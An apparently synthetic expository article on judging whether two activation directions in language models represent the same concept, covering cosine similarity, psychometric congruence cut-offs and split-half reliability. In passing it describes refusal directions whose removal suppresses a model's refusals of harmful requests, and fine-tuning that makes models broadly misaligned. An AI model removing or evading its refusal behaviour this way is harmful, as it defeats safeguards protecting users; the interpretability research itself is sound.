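# When two activation directions count as the same concept: thresholds, chance baselines and rotation

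## Activation directions and what it means for one to replicate

An activation direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour, such as flattery, malice or refusing a request. They use these vectors to detect a concept, by measuring how far the model's activations point along the vector, and to steer the model, by adding the vector to its activations to change what it writes. Each vector is an estimate made from a limited set of examples, using one model and one method. A second team that uses other examples or a retrained copy of the model will get a somewhat different vector, and then has to decide whether it represents the same concept.

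### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Every layer computes two updates and adds them to the list: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP) then works on each token by itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as

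x̃ = x + Attn(x), followed by x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃),

where x is the list for one token as it enters the layer. Because the layers add to x and never replace it, the running total has a name of its own, the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. It is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d, the model's width, is typically several thousand.

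The additions give all layers of a model a common coordinate system, but a concept's direction changes across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks 17 concepts in 29 models and compares the direction at the layer where a concept starts to form with the direction at the layer where it has settled. In 15.4% of cases, the two were almost perpendicular. Anyone comparing two extracted directions therefore has to use the same layer for both, or know that the layers differ.

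### Extracting a direction

Extraction starts from two groups of activations, one from texts that show the behaviour and one from texts that do not. The simplest recipe subtracts the averages:

v = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the mean activation with the behaviour and μ₋ the mean without it. This is the mean-difference direction. Researchers often divide it by its own length, which leaves a unit vector.

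A probe is a linear classifier. It assigns each activation h a score w · h, and a high score means that the concept is present. Researchers can train w by logistic regression, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a classifier with an explicit formula, the Fisher discriminant:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the within-group covariance, which measures how much each coordinate varies among activations with the same label and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to dimensions in which these activations vary a lot. Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to its diagonal. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the mean difference.

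In a toy model with d = 3, activations average (3, 2, 1) on flattering replies and (1, 1, 1) on plain ones, so the mean difference is (2, 1, 0). Inside each group, the coordinates vary independently, with variance 4 in the first and 1 in the others. The probe divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 1, 0). The first coordinate has the bigger gap but is noisier, so the probe gives more weight to the second. The group averages are 1.41 standard deviations apart along the probe, compared with 1.21 along the mean difference.

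Both recipes return d numbers, but the results are different kinds of object. A mean difference is a displacement between two points in the space, while a probe is a rule for scoring a position. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, doubling every value of the first coordinate doubles the first entry of the mean difference, giving (4, 1, 0). The first entry of the probe halves, giving (0.25, 1, 0), so the probe's scores stay the same.

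The distinction also matters in practice. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment, and in all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that steered best.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of agreement between two directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

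where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the toy mean difference and probe it is 2 / 2.5 = .8, an angle of about 37 degrees. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula one level down, to see how well each single example's difference agrees with the average over all of them.

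Cosine ignores length, so two vectors with a cosine of 1 can still affect a model by different amounts if a researcher adds them at their original lengths, as Arditi and colleagues do. Rotating the whole space or stretching it evenly does not change the cosine, but stretching one coordinate does. The doubling described above lowers the cosine in the toy example from .8 to .47, although the activations still carry the same information.

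### Persona vectors and refusal directions

A persona vector is a mean-difference direction for a character trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a method from Chen and colleagues. They prompt a model to act out a trait, such as malice, and separately to suppress it, using 20 prompts in five phrasings. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard responses that fall short on either. They average each remaining response's activations over the generated tokens at one layer, then subtract one group's mean from the other's. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a similar method for altruism, keeping only question pairs in which the altruistic response scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50.

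A refusal direction separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models. At each layer, and at each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, they took the difference in mean activation between the two sets as a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best suppressed refusal when they removed it from the activations and best induced refusal when they added it.

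Later papers use the same formula with different sample sizes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 prompts per group, *HARC* (2026) uses 300, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450. Some also change the contrast. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) builds a second kind of refusal direction from refusing and compliant replies to the same harmless question.

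An activation direction depends on token position as much as on the prompts. *HARC* computes the mean difference between the same harmful and harmless prompts at two positions, which gives the refusal direction after the instruction and a harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only .16 between refusal and harmfulness directions.

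### An older discipline with the same problem

Psychologists met this problem decades earlier in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unmeasured ones, called factors. If five hundred people fill in a questionnaire, their answers to "I enjoy parties" and "I start conversations" will tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis explains this by a factor, which the researcher might name extraversion. A loading measures how strongly one item is related to one factor, and in the simplest case it is the correlation between them. Each factor is therefore reported as a vector of loadings, with one number per item.

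A new sample of people gives a different column. Even with the same data, analysts can rotate the factors without losing fit, so two analysts can report different columns. To claim that extraversion had appeared again in another country, a researcher needed a way to compare two columns. Psychometricians settled on the cosine formula, which they called the congruence coefficient, and later added cut-offs of .85 and .95.

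### What can differ between two extractions

"We extracted it again" can describe six quite different exercises.

| What differs | What the repeat tests | Same coordinate system? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled examples | Whether there were enough examples for a steady estimate | Yes |
| Dataset or prompt format | Whether the direction depends on topic, wording or layout | Yes |
| Decoding seed | Whether chance in the generated text moves the direction | Yes |
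| Fine-tuning seed | Whether a second run from the same starting model arrives at the same direction | Largely |
| Pretraining seed | Whether a model trained again from scratch forms the same concept | No |
| Model | Whether a model with another design or other training data forms it | No, and d may differ |

In the first three rows the network stays the same, so coordinate 7 is the same coordinate in both extractions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the copies start from the same weights, and the evidence suggests that their axes mostly stay the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on different narrow sets of harmful data, which made the copies misbehave well beyond the topic of the training. They then extracted a misalignment direction from each copy. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial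 advice had an average cosine of .77, which would be very unlikely if the copies' axes were unrelated. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure computer code had a cosine of −.04, so the choice of data can eliminate the agreement. Changing only the format can also reduce it. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the medical advice as code while keeping its content lowered the cosine with the original direction to .46.

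Pretraining starts from random weights, so coordinate 7 in one model need not correspond to coordinate 7 in another. If a second toy model stored the same quantities in reverse order, its mean difference would be (0, 1, 2) and its cosine with the first model's would be .2, even though both models represent the same things. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that small models differing only in pretraining seed have coordinate systems related by a nearly random rotation. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* did find that single coordinates carry more meaning than theory predicts, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measured an average alignment of .27 between models' axes, against .25 after a random rotation. That gap is too small to justify taking the cosine between directions from different models directly.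 Psychologists never faced this problem in the same form, because item 7 of a questionnaire is the same question in every sample.

The seeds in the table control different kinds of randomness. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so what it tests depends on what the generator controls. McCann's nine Pythia seeds are nine models, each trained from scratch. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses ten seeds to generate ten random vectors, each added in turn to the same steering vector in one finished model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed seed to divide questions into training and test sets. A direction described as "stable over ten seeds" may therefore have been stable across ten pretraining runs or across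 ten shuffles of one dataset.

The decoding seed has no effect when the model always takes its most probable next token, as in Nguyen and colleagues' work. It also has no effect on a standard refusal direction, because the mean difference is computed from activations on the prompt, before the model generates any text. It can affect persona vectors, which average activations over generated text.

### Three claims of sameness

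Someone who calls two directions the same may mean that the vectors point the same way, that they have the same effect on behaviour, or that they stand for the same concept. Cosine similarity can be used to check the first claim and steering experiments the second, but no single measurement is enough to decide the third.

Steering vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. They built two steering vectors from mean differences and two by numerical optimisation. In Gemma-3 12B, all four raised the rate of mentions by 24 to 28 percentage points on the question set MMLU. The researchers compared the vectors on another set, GPQA, where the cosine between an optimised vector and a mean-difference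 vector never exceeded .04 in absolute value. The four effects on GPQA were also similar but small, so the evidence that different directions can have similar, large effects combines results from two question sets. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that such matches occur partly because later layers barely respond to many directions, so adding one of these to a steering vector hardly changes the output. Similar directions can also differ in effect. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from three question sets had cosines of .33 to .46 with one another, but steering did almost nothing on two of the three sets.

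Agreement between directions does not establish that they represent the intended concept. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) extracted a sentiment direction from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, repeatedly splitting the topics in half and comparing the directions from the two halves. For Yoruba text in the model AfroLlama, the layer with the best agreement reached an average cosine of .943. But a direction built by contrasting long sentences with short ones had an absolute cosine of .997 with the supposed sentiment direction. The extraction had replicated well, but it had found sentence length instead of sentiment. More samples of the same kind of text would only have increased the agreement.

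Two directions can also differ even when steering along them has similar effects. Joad and colleagues extracted refusal directions from 11 categories of request, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between them were typically .4 to .6. Steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportions, so counting refusals alone would suggest they were one direction. But the replies differed: some cited policy, some asked for missing context and some deflected. Another difference appeared only when the safety direction was erased. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

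## Where the .85 and .95 cut-offs come from, and whether they transfer

Psychologists commonly treat two factors as equal when the cosine between their columns of loadings is above .95, and as fairly similar when it is between .85 and .94. Researchers apply the same formula to activation directions, but that alone doesn't justify using the same cut-offs. The cut-offs come from factor analysts' judgements of how similar factors are, and psychologists have found many problems with them.

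### The congruence coefficient

Take the loadings of the same items on one factor in two separate analyses, and call them x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …. The congruence coefficient is

φ(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two columns. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948 as an "unadjusted correlation", and Ledyard Tucker, who took it up in a report of 1951, gave it its present name, according to Abdi (2022), in *Congruence*.

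Pearson's correlation is also a cosine, but it first subtracts each column's average from every entry. There is a good reason to skip that step, as Burt's coefficient does, because a loading of zero means that an item is unrelated to the factor, and subtracting the average moves the zero. Pinneau and Newhouse (1964), in *Measures of Invariance and Comparability in Factor Analysis for Fixed Variables*, imagine one factor whose loadings run from 0 to .85 and another whose loadings have the same-shaped distribution but run from −.85 to .85. If the items come in the same order on both factors, Pearson's formula returns a perfect correlation, even though an item unrelated to the first factor is strongly and negatively related to the second.

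Skipping the subtraction has a cost. Write a and b for the average loadings in the two columns, s and t for their standard deviations, and r for Pearson's correlation. The congruence coefficient is then

φ = (ab + r·s·t) / √((a² + s²)(b² + t²)).

The product ab does not depend on the pattern of high and low loadings, and when most loadings are positive it can be much larger than the other term. The CBU statistics Wiki's *How do I compare a pair of factor loadings?* gives an example with two columns of 14 positive loadings from two versions of one test. The columns have a congruence of .95 but a Pearson correlation of only .55. If they had been uncorrelated, with the same averages and spreads, their congruence would still have been .89.

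### Cut-offs from expert judgement

*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers relied for decades on rules of thumb, with proposed cut-offs ranging from .80 to .95. Paul Barrett, for instance, wanted at least .80 and preferably more than .90.

Haven and ten Berge tried to base the cut-off on data in an unpublished 1977 report, and arrived at .85. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge repeated and broadened their approach in 2006. They asked practitioners of factor analysis to judge how similar factors were, and compared the judgements with the computed coefficients. Values from .85 to .94 corresponded to fair similarity, and above .95 the practitioners' judgements implied that the factors were equal. Lovik and colleagues credit the 2006 paper with a surge in the coefficient's use. Google Scholar listed 377 citations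 of the paper in March 2017 and 655 in May 2019.

The two studies calibrated the coefficient against expert interpretation. At a congruence of about .95, experts stop seeing differences that would change how they interpret a factor. A researcher can infer little from this about how often chance would produce the same value, or whether scores on the two factors would predict the same behaviour.

A Stellenbosch University tutorial (2025) applies the bands to the Big Five personality factors of 919 men and 1,881 women who answered the same 25 items. The coefficients are .99 for conscientiousness, .98 for neuroticism and for openness, .93 for agreeableness and .92 for extroversion, so three factors count as the same in both sexes and two as fairly similar. Rotating the women's factors towards the men's raises agreeableness to .96, which moves it into the "same" category even though the data are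 unchanged. The bands remain standard, and Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) use both in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste–sound correspondences in AI-generated music* to compare how listeners in Argentina, Italy and Japan used twelve rating scales such as "sweet", "sad" and "cold".

Before 2006, psychologists could accept lower figures as evidence that factors matched. Barrett, Petrides and colleagues (1998), in *The Eysenck Personality Questionnaire*, compared four factors from a 90-item questionnaire in 34 countries with the British originals. They had to redo earlier work because the coefficient used until then turned out to measure how far one table of loadings had to rotate to meet the other, and it could reach .98 on shuffled loadings. After rotation, they averaged each factor's congruence coefficients across countries, separately for men and women. The eight averages lay between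 .83 and .92, and they concluded that the factors were strongly replicable. Under the later cut-offs, none of the eight would reach the .95 needed for equality, and one, the .83 for psychoticism among women, would fall below the .85 needed for fair similarity.

### Trouble within psychology

Pinneau and Newhouse used four items to show that a high congruence can mean little. The loadings are .2, .4, .1 and .3 in one study and .3, .2, .4 and .1 in the other. The items that load high in the first study mostly load low in the second, and Pearson's correlation is −.8, yet the congruence is .70. The lowest congruence that any reordering of the second set can give is .67. A high value is close to guaranteed whenever all the loadings share a sign. Congruence can also fall below 1 when the patterns match perfectly. Loadings of .01, .03, .02 and .04 against .91, .93, .92 and .94 give .92, although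 each loading in the second set is exactly .9 higher than its counterpart in the first.

Pinneau and Newhouse warned that, with the factor-analytic method of their day, the first factors of any two studies will almost always match, because the first factor extracted usually has large positive loadings on most items. A recent study by Kojima and colleagues, summarised in *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026), fits this warning. They analysed 145 psychiatric symptom items twice, once from patterns in people's answers and once from the similarity of the items' wording. Both analyses produced a general factor on which every item loaded, and the congruence between the two was .97. The narrower factors differed. For example, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the answers but not in the wording. A reader who saw only the .97 would have concluded that wording and answers have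 the same structure.

A statistically significant congruence coefficient doesn't show that two factors match. The test compares the observed value with what chance would give, and two different factors measured on the same items often have enough in common to beat chance. Davenport made this objection in 1990. As Lovik and colleagues explain it, values below .80 are often significant even when the factors are known to differ. Most psychologists agree that factors with a congruence below .80 do not match, but Barrett already regarded the range from .80 to 1 as a wide grey zone in 1986.

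Lovik and colleagues then tested whether any cut-off works when the right answer is fairly clear. They had Big Five questionnaires from 7,533 people in 4,460 families, and drew 1,000 subsamples with one person from each family. Any two subsamples share about 70% of their members on average, because 2,028 of the families had only one participant. The five factors are clear in the full data, so they should reappear in every subsample. The researchers checked whether the highest congruence picked out the right partner for each factor, and it nearly always did. But the coefficients for the pairs they counted as correctly matched ranged from .47 to almost 1, and many were below .80. They concluded that no single cut-off would work in all situations.

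The coefficient was much better for ranking candidates than for deciding whether a single pair matched, and a researcher with only two columns to compare has nothing to rank. In the worst cases, though, a low value such as .47 may correctly indicate that the factor has not reappeared.

#### The modified coefficient

Some of the low values came from signs. If one team reverses the scoring of a negatively worded item before the analysis and another team does not, the item's loading changes sign and drags the coefficient down, though the factor is the same. Lovik and colleagues therefore propose taking absolute values in the numerator:

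ψ(x, y) = Σ|xᵢyᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²).

In their data, this reduced mismatches from 99 to 1. They restrict it to factor analyses with a simple structure, where each item loads highly on only one factor, and acknowledge that it no longer has a clear geometric meaning.

The modified coefficient makes no sense for activations. Nobody reverse-scores a language model's coordinates, so their signs carry information. A refusal direction and its exact opposite, which would push the model to comply, have a cosine of −1 but a modified coefficient of 1. The modified coefficient also depends on the choice of axes. It is 1 for the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), but rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and the coefficient drops to 0. Two random vectors with normally distributed entries score about .64 however many dimensions there are, because the products of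 their entries can no longer cancel.

### The cut-offs as angles

Two directions with a cosine near 1 differ more than one might expect. If u and v are unit vectors with cosine c, then u is the sum of a component of length c along v and a component of length √(1 − c²) perpendicular to v.

| Cosine | Angle | Length of the perpendicular remainder | Its share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
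| .70 | 45.6° | .71 | 51% |
| .85 | 31.8° | .53 | 28% |
| .95 | 18.2° | .31 | 10% |

At a cosine of .95, where two directions are supposedly equal, adding u to a model's activations is the same as adding .95 of v plus a push about a third as strong in some other direction. At .85 the other push is more than half as strong as the v part, and at .70 it is slightly stronger. The cosine gives the size of that push, but only an experiment can show whether the model responds to it.

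Being "equal" at .95 is also not transitive, as ordinary equality is. Two directions can each have a cosine of .95 with a third but only about .8 with each other. With a cut-off of .85, the cosine between them can be as low as .45. Suppose a team re-extracts a persona vector after every update of a model and checks it only against the previous version. If the vector turns the same way by 18.2 degrees each time, every check will give a cosine of .95, but after five updates the vector will be almost exactly perpendicular to the original.

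### Questionnaires that language models answer

The cut-offs can properly be used on language models if the rows are still questions. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as excessive refusal and unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Contreras then factor-analysed 240 of the items using the first 15 runs, and repeated the analysis on the other 15. The five factors were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Their congruences between the two halves ranged from .957 to .976, above the .95 cut-off that Contreras used for equivalence.

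Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge made their cut-off for this situation. The items are the same in both halves, each has a readable meaning, and a person can compare two columns and judge whether they deserve the same name. The result is still a little weaker than it looks. The same 25 models answered in both halves, so the comparison mostly tests whether models answer consistently, and Contreras chose five factors partly because that solution replicated well. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. Most factors passed it, but the congruence for verbosity fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models.

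High congruence also did not show that the factors measured what their names suggest. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing for the same five traits. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average. Guardedness had a congruence of .968 between halves but a correlation of −.14 with the ratings, so people did not rate models with more cautious self-descriptions as more cautious.

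Readable items also help explain poor agreement. Yanitski and Westbury compared factors computed from only the wording of 50 personality items with factors computed from 874,434 people's answers. The congruence with the best-matching human factor was .92 for openness but only .52 for agreeableness. Agreeableness matched poorly because two of the wording-based factors mix most of the extraversion items with five of the agreeableness items.

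### From loadings to activations

An activation direction can't be inspected in this way. In the Stellenbosch data, anyone who wonders why agreeableness matches less well can compare the two columns and find that item A1 belongs more clearly to the factor among women than among men. Row 2,071 of a persona vector has no wording to consult, and it need not refer to the same thing in a model pretrained from another seed. An expert shown two lists of several thousand activation values can't judge whether they describe one trait, and without such judgements .85 and .95 have nothing to correspond to. A researcher could ask people to compare the texts that two directions produce, but those would be judgements of behaviour, and there is no reason to expect them to change at the same two numbers.

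Loadings also come in common units, so no item can dominate just because of its scale. Activation coordinates have no standard scale, and a few with very large values can largely determine a cosine. Which end of a factor counts as positive is also a convention, so when the coefficient for extroversion in the Stellenbosch tutorial first came out as −.92, the author could flip the sign. The order of subtraction fixes the sign of a mean-difference direction, so a cosine of −.92 between two malice vectors would mean that one points away from malice or that someone swapped the groups.

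The significance of a middling cosine depends on how many entries the vectors have. Cosines between random vectors with entries of mixed sign scatter around 0, with a standard deviation of .20 for 25 entries and .016 for 4,096. A cosine of .2 is therefore unremarkable in the first case and almost 13 standard deviations from zero in the second, although the angle is 78 degrees in both. Real activations spread over far fewer dimensions than the model's width, so this comparison overstates the difference, but it is still considerable. A psychologist using the usual minimum of .80 would say that Li, Dai and colleagues' medical and financial misalignment directions, with their average cosine of .77, do not match. In a space of thousands of dimensions, they plainly have a great deal in common, and it would be useful to find out what they share.

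Two directions can have a high cosine because they share something other than the concept. All-positive loadings inflate congruence because they give every column a large component along the direction whose entries are all equal. Directions from a language model usually have entries of both signs, which largely protects them from that problem, but they can still share a component along some other direction. Sentence embeddings, in which a language model represents a whole sentence as one vector, show how large such a component can be. Among the 50 items that Yanitski and Westbury analysed, pairs from different personality domains had a cosine of about .57, and pairs from the same domain with opposite meanings had one of .58. If a component common to all the items accounts for the whole .57, removing it would lower a cosine of .95 to .88 and one of .85 to .65.

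The subtraction in a mean-difference direction cancels whatever is common to all text but keeps anything that separates the two groups in both datasets. If the replies that act out a trait also tend to be longer or more theatrical than the replies that suppress it, every persona vector built this way will contain some length or theatricality, whatever its trait. Said, Oguntade and colleagues' Yoruba sentiment direction is an extreme case, because its match with sentence length is well above the cut-off for treating two directions as the same.

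The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let u = c + a and v = c + b, where c is the common component, a and b are equally long, and all three are perpendicular to one another. Then

cos(u, v) = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖a‖²),

which is the common component's share of the squared length. If c is theatricality and a and b are two unrelated traits, the cosine reaches .85 when theatricality makes up 85% of each vector's squared length. But c could equally be the true direction for a single trait, with a and b as the errors that come from estimating it on two limited sets of examples. With 15% of the squared length in error, the cosine is again .85, and this time the trait is the same. No cut-off on the cosine can separate the two cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how much of each vector is error.

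## Measuring how repeatable each direction is

Estimation error lowers the cosine between two directions even when both represent the same concept. Researchers can find out by how much by extracting each direction twice, from separate sets of examples, and taking the cosine between the two versions.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, used recordings from ten speakers to compute mean-difference directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. An anger direction built from five speakers and a surprise direction built from the other five had a cosine of .60, which is well below the maximum of 1 but close to the .65 between two anger directions from different speakers. Similarly, two happiness directions from different speakers had a cosine of .60, and happiness and surprise directions had a cosine of .59. Only sadness was clearly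 distinct. The cosine between two sadness directions from different speakers was .58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the nearest other emotion.

A cosine of .60 between two of these directions is no evidence that the emotions differ, because the cosine between directions from two samples of a single emotion is hardly higher. These figures also don't show that Moshi represents anger and surprise in the same way, since a probe at the same layer told the two apart 87.5% of the time for speakers who were not in its training data.

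### Signal and noise in half a dataset

To measure split-half agreement, a researcher divides the examples into two halves, extracts a direction from each and takes the cosine, then averages over many random divisions. Write the two half-sample estimates as

u = μ + e and v = μ + f,

where μ is the mean difference that unlimited data of the same kind would give, and e and f are errors. If the halves have no examples in common, the errors are independent of each other and average out to zero, so u · v is ‖μ‖² on average. The squared length of each estimate is larger, because an error cannot cancel against itself. It averages ‖μ‖² + s², where s² is the total noise variance of a half-sample estimate, summed over all d coordinates. The expected cosine is therefore about

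r = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²) = 1 / (1 + s²/‖μ‖²).

This is the earlier formula for two vectors with a common component, with the signal as the common component. It is an approximation because it divides one average by another, but it was never off by more than .0015 in the eleven combinations of sample size, width and separation that Varshney (2026) simulated in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*.

With m examples per group in each half, the noise variance is

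s² = (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋) / m,

where tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the variances of the activations in the two groups, each added up over all coordinates. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the 1/m decline for the case in which one group is fixed and the other grows. *α-TCAV* (2026) reports the same rate for several other ways of computing a concept vector, but warns that scores calculated from the vectors need not settle down as fast.

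*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio, ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋). This equals ‖μ‖²/s² with one example per group. Using 50 examples per group in each half gives an agreement of .50 when the ratio is .02, and using 200 gives .80.

### The reliability ceiling

Researchers normally build the direction they publish from all their examples, so it is less noisy than either half. Doubling the sample halves the noise variance. Putting s²/2 in place of s² gives

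R = 1 / (1 + s²/(2‖μ‖²)) = 2r / (1 + r),

which is the cosine to expect between the full-sample direction and one from an equally large new sample. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this correction in 1910, for correlations between psychological measurements. A split-half agreement of .90 becomes .95, and one of .10 becomes .18.

The reliability ceiling follows from one more step. A full-sample estimate has an expected cosine of √R with μ itself, because only one of those two vectors contains error. If directions A and B are independent estimates of the same μ, both contain error, and the cosine to expect between them is

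√R_A × √R_B = √(R_A R_B).

Suppose two persona vectors each have a split-half agreement of .50. The Spearman–Brown formula gives R = .67 for both, so the ceiling on their cosine is also .67. If the observed cosine is .60, the cosine without noise would be about .60/.67 = .90, and the angle 26 degrees instead of 53. If both vectors had a split-half agreement of .95, the ceiling would be .97, and most of the gap between .60 and 1 would be a real difference.

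*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies this logic to two directions, one tied to false negatives and the other to false positives. The study splits the patients in half, measures how similar each direction is across the two halves, and compares the cosine between the two directions with those figures instead of with 1. The sample sizes have to match in such a comparison. A raw split-half figure is too low a reference for directions built from all the patients, so it needs the Spearman–Brown correction. The Kuli comparison did not need this correction because every direction in it came from five speakers.

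### How many examples a direction needs

Refusal directions can be very repeatable. Varshney extracted one from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. At six layers, split-half agreement ranged from .979 to .994, and the formula matched each value to within .0008. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate datasets, so any difference in style between the datasets counts as signal and makes the direction look more repeatable. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per group. With the same separation between groups as in Varshney's data, two independent samples of that size would agree at about .92 at the noisiest of the six layers.

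Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of .996 between a refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and the same direction after quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. They took this as a sign that the direction had survived, but did not report how many prompts they used. To assess the figure, Varshney extrapolated split-half agreement from Qwen to the wider Llama model in two ways. With 100 prompts per group, .996 is above the split-half agreement under both extrapolations. With 512 or more, it is below the agreement under one of them, so it could reflect a real change.

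Behaviours other than refusal usually need more data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures how much data steering vectors need to stabilise for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, the thesis computes a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations and compares it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets per size. For most behaviours, the average cosine with the reference was above .9 with 100 pairs and above .95 with 150. Behaviours that responded well to steering generally needed fewer pairs.

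These figures overestimate repeatability because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so they agree with it partly because they share some of its error. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes this bias in brain research, which often compares each participant with a group average that includes that participant. Even if the data are pure noise, the correlation approaches 1/√n for n participants. By the same reasoning, if the pairs were pure noise, a direction computed from m of the n reference pairs would have a cosine of √(m/n) with the reference, which is .45 for 100 pairs out of 500.

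The noise formula makes it possible to remove the overlap. Take a behaviour that only just reaches the thesis's figures:

| Pairs in subset | Cosine with the overlapping reference | Expected with 500 new pairs | Expected between two separate samples of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .90 | .85 | .76 |
| 150 | .95 | .91 | .86 |

Two independent vectors for such a behaviour would need roughly 450 to 600 pairs each to agree at .95, psychology's cut-off for equality. The thesis concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector. That may be true for steering, but a vector re-extracted from 150 new pairs would probably not match the first closely enough to meet the cut-off.

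### Splitting by topic in three languages

Said and colleagues designed their study of sentiment directions around split-half agreement. For English, Hausa and Yoruba, they had 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, four on each of 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement at that layer. Using the same topics for both would have overstated the layer's agreement, because they chose the layer for its high agreement.

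They also kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half. If complaints about late buses had been in both halves, anything peculiar to late buses would have counted as signal. Such a split measures only how much a direction varies with whatever differs between the halves. Three people wrote the messages in each language, each covering their own topics, so the study cannot separate the effect of a topic from that of its writer. This kind of choice mattered in Kuli's results, where roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions disappeared when the directions came from different speakers.

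Said and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 4 and the model AfroLlama. With activations from the final token, they found:

| | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half agreement | .737–.870 | .589–.762 | .101–.399 |
| Probe accuracy at the same layer (chance is .5) | .967–1.000 | .767–.867 | .625–.742 |

Every probe did better than chance, even at layers where the mean-difference direction barely repeated, so good classification doesn't guarantee a repeatable direction. Said and colleagues suggest that different topics may contain different clues to sentiment, each good enough for a classifier. The probes' weight vectors were even less repeatable than the mean differences in all 23 cases they could compare. For English in the smallest Gemma model, repeatability was .516 for the weight vectors and .858 for the mean differences.

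The order of the languages was the same in all 77 complete comparisons across twenty ways of dividing the topics. This order matches the number of tokens per word, which is about 1.1 in English and 2.6 to 2.9 in Yoruba. But three languages are too few to show that tokenization is the cause, and the amount of training text also differs between languages. Individual values were much less stable than the order. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, agreement ranged from −.117 to .275 depending on the division.

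Even the best English direction, estimated twice from separate samples, would fall short of psychology's .95 threshold for "equal". Its split-half agreement of .870 implies a cosine of only .93 between estimates from two samples of 60 pairs each. The weakest Yoruba direction has an agreement of .101 with about 30 pairs in each half, which means the noise variance is nearly nine times the squared length of the signal. Raising that agreement to .90 would take about 2,400 pairs per half, assuming the new pairs covered new topics at the same rate. If the agreement were instead .302, the top of its 95% interval, it would still take about 600.

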